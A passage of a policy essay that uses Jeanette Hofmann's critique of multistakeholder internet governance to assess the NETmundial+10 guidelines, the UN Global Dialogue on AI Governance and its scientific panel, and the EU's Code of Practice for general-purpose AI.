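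Hofmann also acknowledged a flaw in the guidelines. They say that the rule of law should govern multistakeholder processes, which could oblige participants to respect the restrictive laws of undemocratic states. The committee had softened the draft by replacing references to "constitutional principles" and "legal frameworks" with international human rights, but it ran out of time to resolve the problem. Hofmann called on organisations to amend the guidelines and wanted the Brazilians to start a repository for criticism, including criticism of guidelines that people found superfluous.

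Hofmann does not sound here like a believer in the romance she had described, but she had not given up on the model either. In the discussion of surveillance, she argued that multistakeholder approaches could help to hold intelligence services to account. She also urged engineers to explain their work in plainer language, and said of ICANN's acronyms, "I feel excluded knowing that nobody wants to exclude me." Her remark explains some inequalities better than the guidelines do, because acronyms can exclude people even when nobody intends it and there is enough money.

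### Many references and few measurements

By May 2025, according to Cancio, the guidelines had appeared in documents by ICANN's committee of governments, several UN bodies and the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments. Volunteers had translated them into several languages. But referring to the guidelines is easy and does not show that anyone changed a procedure.

Switzerland planned a more serious test. Cancio said officials were looking at how to use the guidelines to assess the Swiss IGF, a national forum of 200 to 300 people. They would examine how it set its agenda, whether its sessions were inclusive and how it reported back, and would probably survey participants. An IGF working group on internet standards also agreed to apply the guidelines to itself. InternetNZ, which runs New Zealand's .nz domain, said in *Strengthening Multistakeholder Internet Governance at NETmundial+10*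 that it would consider testing them. These were all plans by sympathetic organisations. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, an adviser to the committee, wanted to target those less willing, and proposed a measurement system that could be used to name and shame governments for paying lip service.

By December 2025, there was still no agreed system for applying the guidelines. That month, CGI.br requested a method with indicators in *Comments to WSIS+20 Rev2*, its response to a late draft of the WSIS+20 text. It also asked the UN to make the IGF the guidelines' caretaker and to use stronger language than "takes note".

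The UN General Assembly granted none of these requests. Its final text takes note of the guidelines "as a contribution to strengthening Internet governance", which in UN usage means neither approval nor rejection. The Assembly also repeated that each group takes part according to its "respective roles and responsibilities". The 2014 NETmundial principles had used almost the same phrase but called for a flexible interpretation of those roles. The Assembly left out that qualification, so a government can more easily argue that some decisions belong to governments alone.

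Afnic, which runs France's .fr domain, was more positive. It counted the reference among the foundations for better cooperation and called the whole text a success for the "small steps" method. The reference is progress if, as Hofmann said, the UN had behaved as though the 2014 document did not exist. It also bears out her prediction that the statement would not turn the tide.

### Better promises or more procedure?

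The guidelines arguably answer Hofmann's critique. The statement acknowledges that too many processes fail to include people properly, that roles are disputed and that power is unequal. This is close to the less romantic story she called for in 2020. The meeting also illustrates her claim that belief produces effort. InternetNZ described "a deeply held shared belief" among the participants, who responded to the gap between the ideal and the practice by writing guidelines to close it.

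But Hofmann had also criticised the shift of attention from outcomes to process, and the guidelines do little to address this. Only two of the thirteen deal mainly with what a process achieves. One is that decision-makers should consider long-term effects on human rights and development. The other calls for "tangible results", but the positive changes it mentions are to "Internet governance and digital policy processes". By that standard, a process could succeed by improving another process. The last of the twelve steps is for organisers to evaluate outcomes, but it gives no criteria. Neither the guidelines nor the steps include Pattberg and Widerberg's test of success, which is whether the original problem was solved.

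The consultation had asked whether digital problems persist because processes leave stakeholders out, or because stakeholders have different interests and values. The statement mostly attributes past failures to exclusion. It declares that the 2014 principles "have stood the test of time" and that the remedy is to apply them fully. Hofmann had found the same way of thinking among committed believers in multistakeholder governance.

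The guidelines therefore answer her criticism of how people take part much better than her criticism of what they achieve. Their best defence is that procedure can affect results. If organisers had to explain why they rejected an objection, they might reject fewer good ones. The statement goes further, claiming that inclusive processes can assure "better delivery of outcomes", but offers no evidence. Kleinwächter suggested that academics study the guidelines' effects. They could compare processes that follow the guidelines with similar ones that do not, to see which solve more of the problems they take on.

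## What the argument implies for multistakeholder governance of AI

Hofmann based her argument on internet governance. Her public comments on AI have mostly been about information and who manipulates it. At re:publica 2024, a German conference on digital society, she discussed generative AI with Pandu Nayak, Google's chief scientist for search. The conference's announcement, *Responsible AI*, lists topics including the accuracy and bias of AI-generated content and the roles of companies, policymakers and users in keeping information trustworthy. It does not give her views on them.

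Her own talk at the conference shows her position more clearly. According to the abstract in re:publica's *Jeanette Hofmann* (2024), people usually discuss disinformation as a problem of social networks and AI, as if everyone were a potential victim of algorithms. Hofmann proposed treating it as political action and a symptom of democratic decline. A year later, epd's *Internetexpertin* (2025) reported that she told a media forum in Frankfurt that people underestimate the political agenda behind disinformation, and that politicians and traditional media spread it too. She looks for the people behind a problem before she blames the technology, but these remarks don't amount to a theory of who should govern AI.

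Hofmann came closer to that subject on a third panel at re:publica, about what to expect from the Global Digital Compact and who needed to be involved. Governments adopted the compact that September and committed to a UN forum on AI. Her 2016 article and 2020 chapter are about internet governance, however, so the applications to AI below are inferences from her argument, not her claims.

### Should AI borrow the internet's model?

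People who worked on internet governance began recommending its multistakeholder model for AI early on. In *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*, Komaitis (2023) drew three lessons from the internet: AI governance should bring together many kinds of participants because no single one can answer all the questions, include the global South from the beginning, and give civil society a voice. He credited civil society with balancing the commercial interests of companies against the political aims of states.

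Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026) made a fuller case in *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, just before the new forum first met. They praised WSIS for bringing in an unprecedented range of groups, linking digital policy to development and avoiding a global treaty. They thought less of the early AI summits, because those in Britain and South Korea were small, with too many representatives of rich governments and technology companies, and the one in Paris drew mainly Americans and Europeans. They therefore wanted the new forum to build on the IGF and its national and regional meetings.

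They also acknowledged that critics had persistently faulted WSIS for lacking tangible outcomes. They recommend the model even though they admit its results were poor, which is Hofmann's puzzle again. Besides more inclusion, they want each meeting to produce ambitious commitments from every sector, with a transparent way to track them, which would at least make failure visible.

Charles Mok, a former chair of an ICANN users' group, doubts that the multistakeholder model can be applied to AI. In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, he argues that ICANN grew out of unusually favourable conditions. The US government wanted to hand over the administration of the Internet's key resources, and engineers had already worked out how to run them. Domain names also have to be unique, so somebody must coordinate them, and domain name fees fund both ICANN and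 participation in it. People once wanted "one world, one Internet", but hardly anyone wants a single AI for the whole world, and most governments would prefer more competing systems, including some of their own.

Mok's other objection is that AI governance starts with heavy "corporate capture", whereas ICANN included civil society from the beginning. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) shows how concentrated AI development is. By recent estimates, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. Companies in these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Most other countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models.

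Speakers at a 2025 IGF workshop disagreed about how much this matters. According to Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025), Luca Belli contrasted the internet's open, decentralised design with the highly centralised design of AI. Vint Cerf, who helped invent the internet's protocols, replied that people adapt a language model to their own needs whenever they use it. That is true, but it gives them no say over how a company trains its models or when it releases them. Alejandro Pisanty asked why OpenAI, Google and Meta would agree to limit themselves.

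Pisanty's question identifies the main difference. A company that sells domain names has to deal with ICANN, because its names are of little use outside the shared system. An AI developer needs nothing comparable from a global forum and can ignore its conclusions. Concentration also helps regulators, because a rule needs to reach only a few companies. But someone must have the power to impose the rule, and taking part in a discussion does not give anyone that power.

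The subject matter is another difficulty. Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* (2021) observes that such initiatives have often worked well when they had narrow technical aims, but have more trouble with ethics, rights and development, where participants bring conflicting political outlooks. Mok wants decisions made from the bottom up and power shared more widely, but thinks AI will need a new way to achieve this. He doesn't conclude that AI should do without multistakeholder governance.

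### The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

Like the IGF, the UN's new forum discusses policy and makes no binding rules. Governments created it by consensus in August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) describes it as a platform for discussing international cooperation and sharing lessons. It covers subjects from safety and human rights to open-source models, but not military AI. The forum meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York.

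The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after eight months of consultations and 1,532 written submissions. The United Nations' *FAQ* reports over 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 stakeholder entities. But the two ambassadors who chaired the session spoke of 2,200 participants shortly afterwards, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), and EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives more than 4,200.

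Even the lowest figure is large for a new forum, but attendance is weak evidence of who could speak. The United Nations sorted people at registration into "Government, Private Sector, Academia, and Others", so civil society and engineers had to register as "Others". Participants from outside government needed accreditation, and nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity, according to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. An internet user without an organisation could follow the broadcast but not take part in person.

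Governments had a separate segment for national statements. The four thematic discussions were more balanced, since a government representative and a stakeholder representative co-chaired each one. Others could speak there if they had signed up in advance. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions still complained that they had few opportunities to engage directly with governments and that women and Indigenous Peoples were insufficiently represented. They asked for help with visas, at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels, and a way for people who could not get a turn to speak to contribute.

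The forum falls further short of the second promise, democratic policymaking across borders. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write the summary. The United Nations explains that the forum avoids negotiation so that "every country" can take part on an equal footing, but companies, universities and human rights groups have no comparable standing. No participant can overrule the co-chairs, and the forum has no equivalent of the IGF's Multistakeholder Advisory Group.

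#### Forty experts and an 18-page summary

The General Assembly also created a scientific panel to inform the discussion. It has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN Secretary-General recommended them after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, so the United States and China have two each despite their dominance in AI.

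The panel is therefore not multistakeholder in the usual sense, because its members represent no group. It relies on expertise and contributes to the third promise, better outcomes. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first full report in 2027. The experts warned that the evidence policymakers need in order to act may come too late. They found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and wrote that existing governance instruments rarely measure real-world effectiveness. The panel's mandate bars it from prescribing policy, so governments can accept these findings without acting on them.

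The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw convergence in four areas:

- AI holds promise if people weigh its benefits against its risks and countries build capacity as well as gain access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power and skills affect which countries can benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
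- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so international cooperation and multistakeholder engagement are necessary.

The last of the forum's four main findings is that multistakeholder forums like this one are needed. The third finding simplifies a real disagreement. Lawyers writing in EJIL: Talk! compared national statements and found no mention of human rights in those of Türkiye, Japan or the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay invoked international human rights law. The third finding looks like a fiction in Hofmann's sense and not a falsehood, since governments may support a principle they left out of a speech. Joris de Mooij notes in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) that the co-chairs also admitted that views differed on the "scope,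 priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

The more concrete announcements included a pledge on child safety and a network for building AI skills and institutions, both presented by the UN Secretary-General. An online hub displayed more than 350 commitments and initiatives. Hofmann's critique gives a reason not to count these as results yet. Many of the partnerships that Pattberg and Widerberg studied had also registered with the UN and then produced little, so someone would have to check in a few years what the 350 had produced.

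#### From discussion to government talks

The second session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with ambassadors from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because the General Assembly asked them to hold consultations among governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether the forum and the panel continue.

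The AI forum feeds more directly into a government negotiation than the IGF does, but its future is less secure. Other stakeholders can contribute to the consultations, but only governments will decide on the text. In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), de Mooij calls the whole process "member state-led", which describes it better than the UN's image of everyone at the same table.

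People who want more than that image can still use it. The United Nations defines inclusion as a genuine chance to contribute and to see contributions "reflected in outcomes", and civil society can hold the organisers to that definition. In July the five coalitions asked the co-chairs to call for bans or moratoria on some uses of AI, such as biometric mass surveillance, and to adopt a precautionary approach. Neither request appears among the four areas of convergence. The coalitions still called the forum a welcome beginning and proposed improvements, much as participants in ICANN and the IGF have done for years.

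### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is closer to ICANN's work because it has legal effect. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, places duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots. The code sets out how companies can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

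EU lawmakers set each group's role in law before the drafting began, whereas the engineers and activists at WSIS argued over their labels. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may invite model developers and national authorities to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and other companies "may support the process".

Nearly 1,000 participants joined when the work started on 30 September 2024. Thirteen independent experts chaired four working groups. The first dealt with transparency and copyright, the second with identifying and assessing systemic risks (the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models), the third with reducing those risks, and the fourth with the developers' internal governance. The chairs wrote three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and participants commented on each. The final text appeared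 on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

Model developers could also meet the chairs in separate workshops. In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this privileged access had helped large technology companies weaken the code. At the start of the process, the Commission had explained the workshops by saying the code was addressed to these companies, and had promised to share minutes with the other participants. It makes sense to ask developers what they can do in practice, but people exposed to the risks have as much at stake, and minutes let them read an argument only after the meeting, too late to answer it there.

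The changes between drafts do not make clear who had more influence. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. Rights groups lost that point in the final code, which names four risks that signatories with the most capable models must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. But Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went far beyond the Act, and organisations of copyright holders were also dissatisfied. These complaints show that access to the chairs did not give developers everything they wanted, but they do not prove that the result was balanced.

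The participants had no vote on the final text. On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Their role was much like that of ICANN's board. The code's participants have even less power at the final stage than ICANN's, because they have no equivalent of the Empowered Community to challenge the decision.

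The comparison fails because ICANN's board runs a private organisation, whereas the Commission gets its authority from a law passed by an elected parliament and national governments. If the code had failed, the Commission could have written common rules itself. That possibility gave companies a reason to negotiate, which Pisanty could not find at the global level. EU citizens therefore have some democratic control through their ordinary institutions, and multistakeholder drafting adds expertise and criticism to it. People elsewhere use the same models but have no vote in the EU, so for them the promise of democracy across borders remains unfulfilled.

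Hofmann's argument explains only part of this process. The Commission invited far more people than it needed to write rules for a small number of companies, which fits her view that ideals of inclusion influence what organisers do. But it also needed technical knowledge and the developers' cooperation, and these needs explain the separate workshops better than a shared story does. Signatures are a poor measure of whether the code has improved outcomes. The Act allowed the Commission to start enforcing these duties in August 2026, so there has been little time to find out whether the code makes models safer.

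### Questions for the next proposal

The forum in New York and the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland will probably bring more plans for multistakeholder governance. Hofmann made her argument about the internet, but it suggests four questions to ask about each plan.

Organisers often set the stakeholder categories before most participants arrive, in a document such as a registration form or an article of a law. It helps to check which groups are named, which must register as "Others", and whether some may draft while others may only comment.

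One sign of who takes the final decision is whether anyone outside the deciding body can block a text, or at least make the decision-makers explain why they rejected an objection. This is a better sign than the number of invitations or speaking slots, which are easy to count but don't show who decides.

Organisers should say before a meeting what would count as a result, because almost anything can look like progress afterwards. If they promise safer models, then a pledge, a summary or a second meeting is at most a step towards that. Someone independent should check later whether companies or governments changed what they do.

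Participants who want to use the promises of multistakeholder governance to win changes need a commitment specific enough to quote back at the organisers, such as the UN's definition of inclusion. They usually also need a powerful ally, since ICANN's users had the rules on their side in 2026 and still found no support. In AI, that ally could be a legislature, a court or a large customer. Without one, a company that dislikes the outcome can withdraw from the process.
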